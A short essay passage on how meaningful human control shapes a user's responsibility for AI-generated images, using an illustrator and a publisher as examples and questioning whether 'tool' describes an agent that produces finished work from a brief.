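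Meaningful human control helps set the limits of a user's responsibility. Epstein and colleagues hold the user accountable for a result provided that the system follows the user's intentions and behaves predictably. Suppose the illustrator asks a model for an owl in a snowstorm and receives a near-copy of a picture she has never seen. She couldn't have predicted that, so most of the blame belongs with the developer. But if she types a living illustrator's name into the prompt and sells the imitation as her own, she is responsible.

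The same test suggests that the word "tool" fits badly when the user has little control over the result. A person who guides a model through dozens of small changes controls it roughly as a photographer controls a camera. A publisher who gives an AI agent a one-page brief and gets back a finished cover has much less control over the picture. The publisher describes what it wants and then accepts or rejects the result, as it used to do with the illustrator. The agent is doing the job of the illustrator, who was never the publisher's tool.
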